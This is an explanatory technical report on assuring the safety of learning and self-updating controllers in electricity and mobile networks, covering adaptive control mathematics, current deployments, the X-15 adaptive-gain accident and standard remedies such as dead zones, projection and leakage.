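# Safety assurance for learning control systems that update while running in power and telecommunications

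## What is a learning control system that updates while running?

A control system keeps a quantity near a target value by measuring it and acting on the difference. Electricity and telecommunications networks depend on many of them to keep voltage within legal limits, match generation to demand and share radio capacity among phones. Traditionally, an engineer designs the rule that turns a measurement into an action, tests it and then leaves it unchanged. A learning controller gets at least part of that rule from data, through fitted parameters, a learned model or a learned policy. Some learning controllers also change while in service, and each such change is called a runtime update. After enough updates, the running system is no longer the one that engineers tested.

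Controllers that update themselves while running are still rare in power and telecommunications. Most learning controllers either advise human operators or run a model that engineers trained and froze before deployment. The evidence below is therefore uneven. The discussion of relays, frequency and fixed settings describes live grids, but most of the discussion of self-updating controllers draws on specifications, research testbeds and related fields such as flight control.

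### The feedback loop

The plant is the process being controlled. A sensor measures it, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes an action, and an actuator carries out the action. The sensor then measures the plant's response, and the loop repeats.

One grid example is voltage control on a feeder, the local line that carries power from a substation to homes. On a sunny afternoon, rooftop solar panels raise the feeder's voltage. That voltage is the plant, and the inverter that connects the panels to the line contains the other three parts. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes a "volt-var" mode in which the inverter measures the voltage, reads a value off a curve, and absorbs or supplies that amount of reactive power. Reactive power is the part of an alternating-current flow that does no net work but shifts voltage. The utility specifies the curve,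 and the inverter's response usually pushes the voltage back towards its nominal value.

In the mobile example, a base station with many antennas aims radio beams at users. *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026) describes a control loop for this, based on a use case from the O-RAN Alliance. The Alliance is the industry body that writes specifications for open, multi-vendor radio access networks, which consist of base stations and the software that runs them. A machine-learning model receives phones' GPS coordinates, performance measurements and the current beam settings, and recommends new settings. The base station applies them, and the model then receives new performance measurements. Radio conditions in the cell are the plant, and the antenna array is the actuator.

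The model in that loop carries a version number because its designers expect to replace it periodically. The inverter's curve stays the same until someone edits it. So the rate at which a learning controller acts can be independent of the rate at which it changes. One controller may act a hundred times a second on a model that has not changed for a year, while another may act once an hour and refit itself every time.

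### A ladder of change

| Step | What changes | How often | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | Nothing between reviews | When the network changes, after a malfunction, or at a periodic check | Network engineers, after a study |
| Scheduled settings | Which preset value is active | By clock, temperature or load | Engineers, once, for the whole schedule |
| Classical adaptive control | A few parameters in a known formula | Continuously | Engineers approve the formula and the adjustment rule, never the individual values |
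| Periodic offline retraining | The whole model | When enough new data has built up | The operator, version by version |
| Continual online learning | The model or policy itself | As data arrives | Someone approves the starting model and the update rule; nobody approves each change |

Protection relays, which detect short circuits and trip circuit breakers, have fixed settings. *Best Protection Practices for HV and EHV AC-Transmission Systems* (2018), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists new equipment, a changed network layout, a relay that operated wrongly, and a routine recheck as reasons to restudy these settings. A study of a wide area should include thousands of simulated faults.

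Scheduled settings change, but only among values that someone has already examined. *Commonly Asked Questions and Answers*, from the US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, gives the example of capacitor banks that utilities switch by time of day or air temperature.

Runtime updates in the proper sense begin with classical adaptive control, and a little mathematics shows why engineers accept them there. Annaswamy (2023), in *Lessons from Adaptive Control*, gives the simplest case. Suppose the plant's output is *y* = φᵀθ, where φ is a list of measured signals and θ a list of fixed but unknown constants. The controller holds an estimate θ̂, predicts ŷ = φᵀθ̂, and finds the prediction error *e* = ŷ − *y*. It then adjusts the estimate by the rule

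dθ̂/dt = −η *e* φ,

where η is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Now let *V* be the squared distance between θ̂ and the true θ. Differentiating gives d*V*/dt = −2η*e*², which is never positive. The estimate therefore never moves further from the truth, whatever data comes in. Engineers can approve the rule once and leave the values to look after themselves.

The proof assumes that the formula has the right structure, that θ is constant and that the measurements are clean. Control theorists established stability for linear plants in 1980, but robustness to disturbances and unmodelled behaviour came only in the following decade. The prediction error can also shrink to zero while the parameters stay wrong, unless the signals vary enough to expose the difference, a condition called persistent excitation. This matters for everything above this step of the ladder. Annaswamy presents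 it as a strength, since the controller performs well despite imperfect learning. For an assessor, it also means that months of good performance on a quiet network do not show that the controller has learned the network correctly.

Periodic offline retraining replaces far more than a few parameters, but it produces discrete versions that people can inspect. In the design that *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes, retraining starts when enough new samples have accumulated. The new model must pass governance checks on licensing, explainability and test coverage before the system signs it and sends it to the live controller, and the operator can return to an earlier version if something unforeseen happens. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) gives an example of validation in which an operator wants software to divide a base station's capacity among urgent traffic, high-volume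 traffic and traffic from small sensors. The operator trains several candidate algorithms, tests them on unseen data with different traffic patterns, user numbers and bandwidths, and publishes those that perform well in a catalogue. The catalogue can also record the conditions under which each algorithm works best, which provides a rough operating envelope.

Continual online learning removes the pause between versions. The O-RAN Alliance bars untrained models from the network and allows online training only to fine-tune a model that has already been trained offline. *Intelligence and Learning in O-RAN for Data-driven NextG Cellular Networks* (2020) explains that learning algorithms usually start from random values, and a controller acting on those values could cause outages. The rule is sensible, but it does not by itself limit how far a model may move from its validated starting point after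 a year of fine-tuning.

The distinction between the adaptive and the online steps is becoming less clear. Topcu and Thorpe, in *From adaptation to estimation*, represent a plant as a weighted sum of neural networks and update only the weights in that sum while running, using a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method. The filter also tracks how uncertain the weights are, and the controller enforces its safety limits for every plant model consistent with the current estimate. Their experiments used robotic and aerospace systems, so there is little evidence yet of how the method would work on a feeder or a cell, but it is attractive because it keeps the neural networks fixed and limits runtime change to a few weights.

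### How much time there is to act

| Sector | Function | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Protection relays | Under about 150 milliseconds to clear a fault |
| Power | Primary frequency response | Starts within seconds, acts over 10–60 seconds |
| Power | Voltage regulation | Roughly seconds for inverters, tens of seconds or more for mechanical devices |
| Power | Secondary frequency control | 1–10 minutes |
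| Power | Dispatch and reserves | 10 minutes to hours |
| Mobile | Radio scheduling | Under 10 milliseconds |
| Mobile | Near-real-time radio control | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| Mobile | Network-wide optimisation | Above 1 second |

The relay figure is the usual critical limit for clearing a fault on the highest-voltage lines, including the time the breaker needs to put out the arc. According to ENTSO-E, modern equipment can generally clear a fault in under 100 milliseconds. The frequency figures come from the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), written for operators and trainers by NERC, the North American grid reliability body. When a large generator trips, the energy stored in spinning machines slows the fall in frequency. Governors then stop the fall by automatically raising the output of the remaining generators, but secondary control is needed to bring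 frequency back to normal. Secondary control is run mostly by central software, using measurements that typically arrive every two to six seconds. Voltage regulation has no comparable official set of timescales, and its entry in the table is a rule of thumb. It reflects the speed of electronic inverters and the wear on tap changers and capacitor switches when they move too often.

Grid engineers deliberately keep these layers separate. Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, call this separation the foundation of bulk power system operation because it lets engineers treat stabilisation, frequency regulation and economics as separate problems. They can design the slow layer on the assumption that the fast one has already settled. Learning adds another process with its own speed, and if a controller adapts about as fast as a neighbouring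 layer acts, engineers need to check that assumption again.

Mobile networks have a similar hierarchy, built around a software platform called the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). A non-real-time RIC runs applications called rApps, which set policy on timescales above a second. A near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which handle tasks such as balancing load and handing a phone over from one cell to the next. Below 10 milliseconds, the base station's own scheduler handles control. Lacava, Bonati and colleagues (2025), in *dApps*, propose adding learned software, called dApps, at this level too. Their control loops on research testbeds took under 450 microseconds on average. As of August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) still classed dApps as a research-stage extension outside the standard tiers.

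These budgets are tighter than they appear because the same interval must also cover collecting data, sending it and carrying out the command. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision software in network control loops, also distinguishes the acknowledgement of a command from the later change in measured performance. Only the change in performance shows that the command worked, so a controller that learned from acknowledgements would learn only that its commands arrive.

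How quickly a controller must act also determines what kind of supervision is possible. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A person has time to review a proposed dispatch action, but relays and radio schedulers act too quickly for human review, so any check on their actions has to be automatic.

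### Fault, error, failure and related terms

Engineers use several everyday words in narrow senses, most of which go back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A **failure** is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An **error** is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A **fault** is the judged or supposed cause of an error. **Reliability** is continuity of correct service, and **safety** is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. **Security** combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, so that only authorised people can read, alter or use the system. The paper leaves out **hazard**, which safety engineers define as a potential source of harm.

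An invented example shows how fault, error, failure and hazard differ. A technician replaces a voltage sensor on a feeder and enters the wrong scaling, so every reading is 3 per cent low. The wrong scaling is the fault, and the false voltage now in the controller's memory is the error. The failure occurs when the controller allows a reading of 3 per cent above nominal, which looks acceptable, while the true voltage is about 6 per cent above nominal and the legal ceiling is 5 per cent. The excess voltage is a hazard because it could damage household appliances on the line or, at worst, start a fire. If a separate relay then disconnects the feeder, nobody is hurt but customers lose power, so the system has stayed safe but stopped being reliable. If an intruder had altered the scaling on purpose, the chain of events would be the same, but the problem would be one of security.

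If a learning controller has refitted itself on those readings for three weeks, the technician removes only the original fault by correcting the scaling. The controller's parameters still reflect the false readings, so a second fault remains where no technician made a mistake.

### The difficulty for assurance

Conventional assurance divides a system's life into two phases, development and use. Development ends and use begins when someone decides that the system has passed its acceptance tests. Avižienis and colleagues count every later modification as maintenance, which they treat as a form of development, and they assume that it involves an external agent such as a repairer or a remote software reload. Because someone makes each change, it can be reviewed. Safety standards likewise assume that developers verify a fixed design and then control changes to it.

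A controller that updates itself fits neither phase. Its changes are development by this definition, but no developer makes them, and they happen during normal operation. Repeating the acceptance tests for each change is infeasible, because a controller that updates once a minute produces 1,440 versions a day, and a relay-style study with thousands of simulated faults could not keep up. A simpler safeguard, the common integrity check that compares running software with a stored fingerprint of the approved version, is also useless for a file that is supposed to change.

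Forbidding runtime updates may be the right choice for many uses, but a frozen model can lose accuracy. CISA lists this problem, model drift, among the risks of AI in operational technology, and says it can occur when new data no longer resembles the training data or when the process itself has changed. Power and telecommunications networks do change, as feeders gain solar panels and cells gain users. These changes make the safety evidence for a frozen controller out of date, just as updates do for a learning one. Adaptive control partly avoids the problem by proving properties of the update rule, under assumptions that a short formula can satisfy. Engineers have no proof of similar generality for a large neural network that keeps training on live traffic, so they have to limit what its outputs can do or slow its updates enough for people to review them.

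## Where do power and telecoms networks use them today?

Grid and telecoms companies mostly use machine learning to inform people. They far less often send a trained model's output straight to equipment, and they even more rarely let a model control equipment while it is still learning. Deployments fall into four levels. At the first, the software only advises, and an operator decides and acts. At the second, the software prepares a specific action and carries it out once a person approves. At the third, a frozen model acts in a closed loop, with nobody approving individual actions. At the fourth, the model in the closed loop is still learning.

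Suppliers use "AI-driven" for all four, and sometimes for software that doesn't learn, so each deployment has to be classified by what it does. Most of the power examples below come from live control rooms, and the descriptions usually come from the companies that run them. The evidence for mobile networks comes mainly from standards.

### Forecasts and recommendations in grid control rooms

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes two forecasting tools in service. ERCOT manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. One tool predicts how much charge the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts consumption by large flexible loads, which are big customers that can shift or cut their demand. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day or a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages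 seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff read the results in an internal web tool, which does not send commands to generators or batteries.

ERCOT updates these forecasts every hour, which it can do without changing the models. A tool for detecting incorrect market prices was still in development in August 2025, although the rule-based checks it would replace had missed some errors for more than six months. Uses closer to control, such as calculating a secure and economical dispatch faster, are listed only as possibilities. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, was also cautious about its own trials and expected the technology to take time to reach its potential.

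Recommendations about grid topology, the pattern in which lines and substations connect, come closer to control. An operator can divert power from an overloaded line at almost no cost by opening or closing switches, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. Germany spent €2.9 billion on managing congestion in 2024. *GridOptions*, a tool built by the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, proposes switching schedules for the next day. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls it the first decision-support tool of its kind in real control rooms.

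Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the software in *GridOptions Tool*. The first version covers nine substations on a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Each evening, the software calculates approximate power flows for the next day for every switch configuration that passes some basic filters. It then searches for schedules that keep lines within their limits without too much switching, and narrows them to about 20 or 30. TenneT already uses a commercial simulator for operations, and this simulator checks the remaining schedules with the full power-flow equations. The operator then chooses one. The whole calculation may take an hour, which is acceptable because it runs the evening before.

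The paper lists "Artificial Intelligence" as a keyword, but no step in this process learns from data, and the tool searches the same way after a year of use. This prominent example of AI in the control room is therefore not a learning controller, so its safety case is simpler.

A faster tool from Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany, also relies on search. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes its genetic algorithm, which alters candidate topologies at random and keeps the better ones. The tool runs on graphics processors, evaluates tens of thousands of candidates a second and finishes the whole job in under 15 minutes. Planners at two European operators were evaluating it in May 2026.

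The 15-minute limit leaves planners time to review what the software proposes, since German planners typically spend about 45 minutes on this step and Belgian planners aim for under 30. The tool skips short-circuit and dynamic stability calculations, so planners run those studies themselves where necessary. Westerbeck and colleagues also mention the learned alternative, in which a policy needs computationally intensive training in advance but then produces results quickly, provided that the grid resembles its training data. They describe large-scale use of any kind of topology optimisation as still limited.

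### From a recommendation to an automatic action

The clearest case of a trained model in live grid control comes from the Nagano region of Japan, where the network carries power over long distances and solar panels have made voltages less steady. The local utility, Chubu Electric Power Grid, used to hold its generators to voltage setpoints calculated for the most severe conditions. Transformer taps and reactive power equipment therefore did most of the adjusting, and their increasingly frequent operation risked raising maintenance costs. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes the replacement method, in which engineers calculated the best equipment settings for a year of historical grid conditions and trained models on the results. The models now use live data to calculate settings for the generators as well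 as the other equipment.

This method has been in operation since 16 May 2023, which makes it substantial live evidence, though the utility is reporting on its own system. The model learns offline and does not update while controlling the network. Its year of data covers each season only once and includes nothing from solar panels installed later, which leaves it open to drift.

Chubu's system is harder to place between advice and closed-loop control. Fukuzawa and colleagues conclude that operators can achieve optimal voltage control "with the assistance of AI". That could mean an operator accepts each setting, or only watches while the equipment applies the model's settings. Having to accept each setting would let the operator stop a bad one before it reaches a generator, rather than having to notice it afterwards.

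According to NEDO, the Japanese agency that funds new energy technology, Hitachi installed software in north-eastern Thailand that calculates voltage commands for the transmission grid of the state utility EGAT. In the first phase, from January 2023, operators carried out the commands by hand, which let them compare each one with their own judgement before anyone connected the software to the equipment. The software is an optimiser, and NEDO describes no learned component in it, but the same staging would suit a learned controller equally well.

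Automatic control by itself is common. The Illinois utility ComEd lets software regulate voltage on its feeders and credits the programme with saving over 65 gigawatt-hours, according to T&D World's *ComEd's VO Program Saves Over 65 GWh of Energy*. The article does not suggest that the software learns. Utilities evidently accept closed-loop control when they know the rule it follows, but hesitate when the rule comes from data.

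*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reports that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation, but it presents Entergy Louisiana as a successful closed-loop case. Entergy's software uses smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them. It also automatically reroutes power and isolates problems, which has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption.

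Replacing a transformer is maintenance, and a crew decides how to act on the prediction. Rerouting power is control, but utilities have long done it with conventional automatic switches, so the totals do not show that a learned model operated anything. Any count of prevented outages also depends on an estimate of how many would have happened otherwise, and the figures do not include one. The footnote for the figures names a trade article about disaster readiness but gives the web address of a story about a different company. Until Entergy publishes how a prediction leads to a switching command, the safest reading is that it uses predictions to plan maintenance and an unknown kind of automation to reroute power.

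Stewart and colleagues recommend matching human oversight to the consequences of an error. They would let software write outage messages to customers unattended, but they say a person should supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker. They put autonomous grid control in their highest category of consequence. NERC had taken a similar position in a November 2024 white paper, saying that operators should make the final decision.

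| System | Task | Learning | Who acts | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT forecasts | Predict battery charge and large loads | Trained models | Staff, using the forecasts | In service, 2025 |
| TenneT GridOptions | Propose next-day switching schedules | None; a search | Operator chooses | In control rooms |
| Elia Group optimiser | Propose switching within 15 minutes | None; a search | Planner reviews | Under evaluation, 2026 |
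| Chubu voltage control | Set generators, taps and reactive power equipment | Offline, on a year of data | Operators with AI assistance; approval step unclear | In service since May 2023 |
| EGAT voltage control | Calculate voltage commands | None in the published description | People, by hand, in the first phase | Demonstration from January 2023 |
| ComEd voltage optimisation | Regulate feeder voltage | None in the published description | Software | In service |
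| Entergy Louisiana | Predict transformer failures | Predictive model | Crews; role of automatic switching unclear | In service |

### Language-model assistants

Grid operators and utilities use language models as assistants that read and summarise information. California's grid operator, CAISO, is piloting an assistant called Genie, which picks out the important details in free-text outage reports and relates them to other system data. Southern California Edison has built a chatbot called Orca for the engineers who run its communications network. Orca looks up answers in the company's telecom manuals and data, so its answers can change when a document changes, even if the language model does not.

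EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows two more. The first, aLLarMa, answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and recently began suggesting basic actions. EPRI keeps operational data separate from the language model and claims that this design eliminates hallucinations (confident false statements). That is a strong claim for any language model, but utilities can look for counterexamples using EPRI's free online demonstration.

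The second, Raphson, is an assistant for engineering studies. An engineer sets an objective and approves a scope of work, and Raphson then sends software agents to run simulations and write reports. After a session, it stores lessons about the user, the project, particular equipment and any procedure it has worked out, and it checks whether a new lesson contradicts or reinforces an old one. An agent for relay protection can remember which solutions succeeded or failed and reuse them.

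Raphson can work with commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or with models on a utility's own computers. Its memory is stored outside the model, so the assistant's behaviour can change while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. An integrity check on the weights would not detect months of accumulated lessons. For assurance purposes, a memory that shapes later decisions should be treated like a runtime update, because one wrong lesson about a relay could carry over into the next study. The risk is currently limited because Raphson works on simulations and EPRI calls its protection trials research experiments. However, the protection agent can check and update relay settings within a study, and those settings could reach the live grid if an engineer adopts them.

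### Controllers and standards in mobile networks

Open radio networks have a defined place for learned software to act, the RAN Intelligent Controllers. A person could approve the policy that an rApp sends before an xApp turns it into commands to base stations. The commands come too fast for a person to approve, so an xApp that does more than report operates in a closed loop from its first day. Its model may be frozen or may update while it runs.

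How learning systems are updated may differ between applications in the same network. *The Evolution of Open RAN*, a paper from the industry group 5G Americas, explains that Open RAN lets operators use third-party software to optimise radio functions. One operator could therefore run applications from several suppliers, each with its own approach to retraining, and those applications could also issue conflicting commands. The O-RAN Alliance requires offline training first even for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, according to *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, a research group's notes on the specifications.

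3GPP, which writes the global standards for mobile networks, has its own framework for AI in the radio network. Data collection supplies both a training function and an inference function, which runs the trained model. The model's output goes to an "actor", the part of the network that carries out the decision, and the results return as feedback. A separate deployment step moves each new or updated model from training into use. 3GPP's *AI/ML management use cases and requirements* adds that training must come before deployment, can start on request, and may take place in a different function from the one that uses the model.

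This arrangement suits periodic retraining, but separating training from use is only as effective as the inspection between them. An operator could automate the whole process, so that poor performance triggers retraining and the new model goes live without anyone checking it. The system as a whole would then still be learning in service, even though each version of the model was frozen.

Standards writers expect models to need attention after launch. 3GPP's *AI/ML Management* calls for management throughout a model's life, since a deployed model can directly affect how the network behaves. A draft study, 3GPP's *TR 28.858* (2024), covers the handling of trained models that underperform in live networks. By December 2025, AI work had spread so widely through the organisation that another draft, 3GPP's *TR 22.850* (2025), catalogued it group by group. These documents are good evidence of what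 networks will be able to do, but we can infer little from them about what any operator has switched on.

Operators tend to describe their progress in automation on a scale from TM Forum, a telecoms industry association. At level 0 people do everything, and at level 1 software helps with repetitive tasks. Level 2 allows closed loops for particular equipment under set conditions. At level 3 software adjusts to changing conditions within one part of the network, at level 4 it predicts problems and acts across several parts, and at level 5 it runs every service without people. The scale measures how much work people have handed over to software, so a system of fixed rules could score higher than a learning model that only gives advice. Reaching level 4 therefore doesn't show whether an operator's models change in service.

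### Evidence of online learning, and of vendors' claims

None of the grid deployments described above is documented as using a controller that changes its own weights while operating live equipment. Chubu's comes closest, but its training is separate from its control. For mobile networks, there are testbed experiments, specifications that allow online learning, and proposals such as *Online Learning at a Near-Real Time RIC* (2023). That patent application covers a way to ask the near-real-time controller to train a model by sending it the model's structure, the training preferences and a description of the data. Applicants can file a patent application without having run the idea in any network.

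Public evidence of true online learning in live control is very limited, but some networks may still use it. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their update methods private, and a utility that buys a finished product may never learn what they are. Smaller utilities are the most exposed to this problem because they often buy tools with built-in models and, as Stewart and colleagues observe, lack the bargaining power to have them changed.

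Product claims need careful reading for the same reason. The Idaho study's table of commercial products lists Grid Aware, from Google and its sister project Tapestry, as the example of autonomous grid control. The table describes software that adjusts protection settings and reacts by itself to changes in frequency, voltage and topology, but the only reference is Tapestry's home page. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Voltage optimisation is one potential use, but those devices should not all be counted as AI controllers.

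Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, expects an AI tool from Hitachi to cut the time for studies of new power stations by up to 80 per cent. These studies now take 18 to 27 months. The 80 per cent figure is a forecast made before pilots due in the winter of 2025–26, but outsiders may eventually be able to test it, because applicants will still have access to the conventional study as a baseline. For a controller, the equivalent evidence would be a dated history of every model version and a log showing which commands a person approved. A utility can require both in a purchase contract and could use them to establish which of the four levels it had bought.

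## How does a learning controller go wrong when nothing has broken?

A controller can follow its update rule exactly, with sound hardware and accurate sensors, and still make the system it controls unstable. Engineers learned this from adaptive control, decades before anyone considered using a large neural network to control a grid. Their evidence comes from aircraft and mathematics, not from live power or telecoms networks. This section describes one experiment with a learned policy, which ran in a grid simulator, and the worked examples here are calculations.

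### The X-15 and its adaptive gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect on the way down, so no single gain (the strength of a controller's response to a given error) suited both. One of the three aircraft therefore carried a controller that set its own gain. It monitored the frequencies at which instability would first appear, as Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. It lowered the gain if it detected oscillation there and otherwise raised it, so the aircraft was always meant to fly close to the limit of stability.

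The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well on most of its 65 flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) rates the aircraft that carried it as superior to the fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate.

The rule relied on detecting oscillation, which wasn't always possible. Slack in the mechanical linkages hid small movements, so the gain drifted above the stable limit during steady flight, and the controls shook briefly once the aircraft moved enough to take up the slack. Large or rapid pilot commands caused worse trouble because they saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable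 in roll, and traces the loss of control at the end of the last flight to the same problem.

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of that last flight, on 15 November 1967, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Starting a minute after launch, arcing in a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Michael Adams, went into a spin soon afterwards and recovered after about half a minute. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

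Arcing occurred on this flight, so it is not a pure case of failure without a fault. But the arcing had stopped 44 seconds before the oscillation started, and the controller had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the oscillation, and think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the adaptive system off.

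Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that one control surface lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness. Their model reproduced the drift in heading, the dive and the oscillating gain, but not the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure, and they conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. That conclusion goes too far, because the simulation tests recovery from an assumed failure, while the real accident involved an electrical disturbance, misleading instruments and an overloaded pilot.

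### Rohrs's result

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the stability proofs for linear plants left out much of how real plants behave. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between an input and its effect. But real plants have fast behaviour that no model includes, such as flexing metal or a slow sensor, and disturbances that nobody can remove, such as the paper's example of 60-hertz hum from the mains.

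The weak point is the update rule, which sets a controller parameter by multiplying the error by a measured signal and accumulating the product over time. Suppose the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes *a* and *c*. If the waves are in step, their product averages *ac*/2, so the parameter grows by an average of *ac*/2 every second for as long as the waves last. Rohrs and colleagues call the update rule an infinite-gain operator because a small steady input eventually produces an arbitrarily large output.

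As the controller's gain rises, it starts to excite fast dynamics that the model left out, and the loop becomes unstable. A disturbance at any frequency, even a constant one, can cause this. So can a sinusoidal command at a frequency where the unmodelled lag makes each correction reinforce the error.

Part of this argument was heuristic, and they checked it by simulation. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) appeared under the same title, with a note about the long discussion it had provoked and a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. The warning was fair for the algorithms of the time. It also showed designers what to change, because the trouble comes from a parameter that keeps growing after the controller has stopped learning anything useful.

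### Persistent excitation and bursting

Without persistent excitation, a controller can predict well while its parameters are wrong. The formal condition is that over every time window of some fixed length *T*, the measured signals φ must vary by a minimum amount in every direction:

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ α*I*, taken from *t* to *t* + *T*, for some α > 0 and every *t*.

Suppose a controller is estimating how a feeder's voltage responds to real power and reactive power. The true sensitivities are 2 and 3 in some unit, but real and reactive power always rise and fall by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of the sensitivities, 5, so estimates of 4 and 1 fit just as well. Measurement noise can make the estimates drift for weeks among pairs that add up to 5 without changing the prediction error.

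The estimates may eventually drift to values that make the loop unstable. The plant then starts to oscillate, which gives the controller the varied data it had lacked and lets it correct the estimates. The oscillation dies down and the drift begins again. Control engineers call this bursting. An operator would see a short disturbance that had no apparent cause and cleared up by itself, and might reasonably close the ticket.

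The obvious remedy is to add a test signal, but this deliberately disturbs the plant. A utility that used one to learn about a feeder would have to change its customers' voltage. Annaswamy describes choosing the signal's frequencies to excite the part of the plant being learned but not the unmodelled part. In a simulation, this approach did about as well as an alternative when the model was complete and better when it was incomplete.

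### A gain that rises until the loop fails

A plant with one output and one adjustable gain is enough to show the whole process. Its output *y* should stay at zero, and it obeys

d*y*/dt = *y* + *u* + *d*,

where *u* is the controller's action and *d* is a constant disturbance. Left alone, *y* runs away, because it feeds its own growth. The controller applies *u* = −*ky*, which stabilises the plant if the gain *k* is above 1. It also raises the gain by d*k*/dt = *y*² for as long as any error remains.

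Without a disturbance or a delay, the rule is sound. *y*² + (*k* − 1)² stays constant, so if the gain *k* starts at 2 and the error *y* at 0.5, the error decays to zero and the gain levels off at about 2.12.

Now set *d* to 0.5 and let each action take effect 0.1 seconds late, a delay that the designer ignored. The error settles near *d*/(*k* − 1), which is never zero, so the gain never stops rising. Putting that error into the update rule and integrating from *k* = 2 gives

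(*k* − 1)³ = 1 + 3*d*²*t*,

with *t* in seconds.

| Time | Gain | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 minute | 4.6 | 0.14 |
| 10 minutes | 8.7 | 0.065 |
| 30 minutes | 12.1 | 0.045 |
| 62 minutes | 15.1 | 0.036 |

The delayed loop is stable only up to a gain of about 15.1. At that limit, the gain equals √(1 + ω²), and the loop oscillates at a frequency ω that satisfies tan(0.1ω) = ω, about 15 radians a second, or 2.4 cycles a second. Above that gain, each correction arrives late enough to enlarge the swing it should have reduced. Larger swings make *y*² larger, so the gain rises faster, and the rule cannot lower it.

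By then the error has fallen by more than 90 per cent. A performance chart would have shown steady improvement for an hour, and an alarm set on the size of the error would not have sounded until the loop was already unstable. The disturbance could be something as ordinary as a small sensor offset, a steady load or the actions of a second learning controller nearby.

### Dead zone, projection and leakage

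Designers have three standard ways to stop this drift. A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. Projection keeps the parameter inside a preset range, here by capping the gain. Leakage continually pulls the parameter back towards a chosen value, here zero. All three keep the example stable, but they leave a larger error than the 0.036 that the unprotected controller reached just before it failed.

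| Method | Setting | Gain settles at | Remaining error | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No adaptation while the error is below 0.1 | 6 | 0.10 | A disturbance above about 1.4 |
| Projection | Gain capped at 10 | 10 | 0.056 | A longer delay |
| Leakage | d*k*/dt = *y*² − 0.00064*k* | 8 | 0.071 | A disturbance above about 1.4 |

The dead zone's width has to match the largest disturbance the plant will face. If *d* were 2 instead of 0.5, the error would stay outside the dead zone until the gain reached 21, well past the stable limit. A wide enough dead zone would keep the gain within that limit, but it would leave a larger permanent error under normal disturbances.

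Projection works for a constant disturbance of any size, but the designer must know the highest safe gain, which can change. If a utility rerouted a communications link and the delay doubled to 0.2 seconds, the limit would drop to about 7.2 and the cap of 10 would allow instability. The cap would also block adaptation the plant needs if an actuator lost more than 90 per cent of its strength, because the controller would then need a gain above 10. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a form of projection to guarantee robustness to unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear plants whose internal states the controller can measure.

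Leakage remedies drift but can cause a form of bursting. If the disturbance disappears, *y* falls to zero and the learned gain leaks from 8 to 1 in about 54 minutes. Below 1 the plant is unstable again, so the output grows until *y*² pushes the gain back up. The output then dies away and the leak resumes. The quieter the plant has been, the further the gain falls before the first surge. Leaking towards a safe value such as 5 would avoid this, but the designer would need to know a safe value, as with projection.

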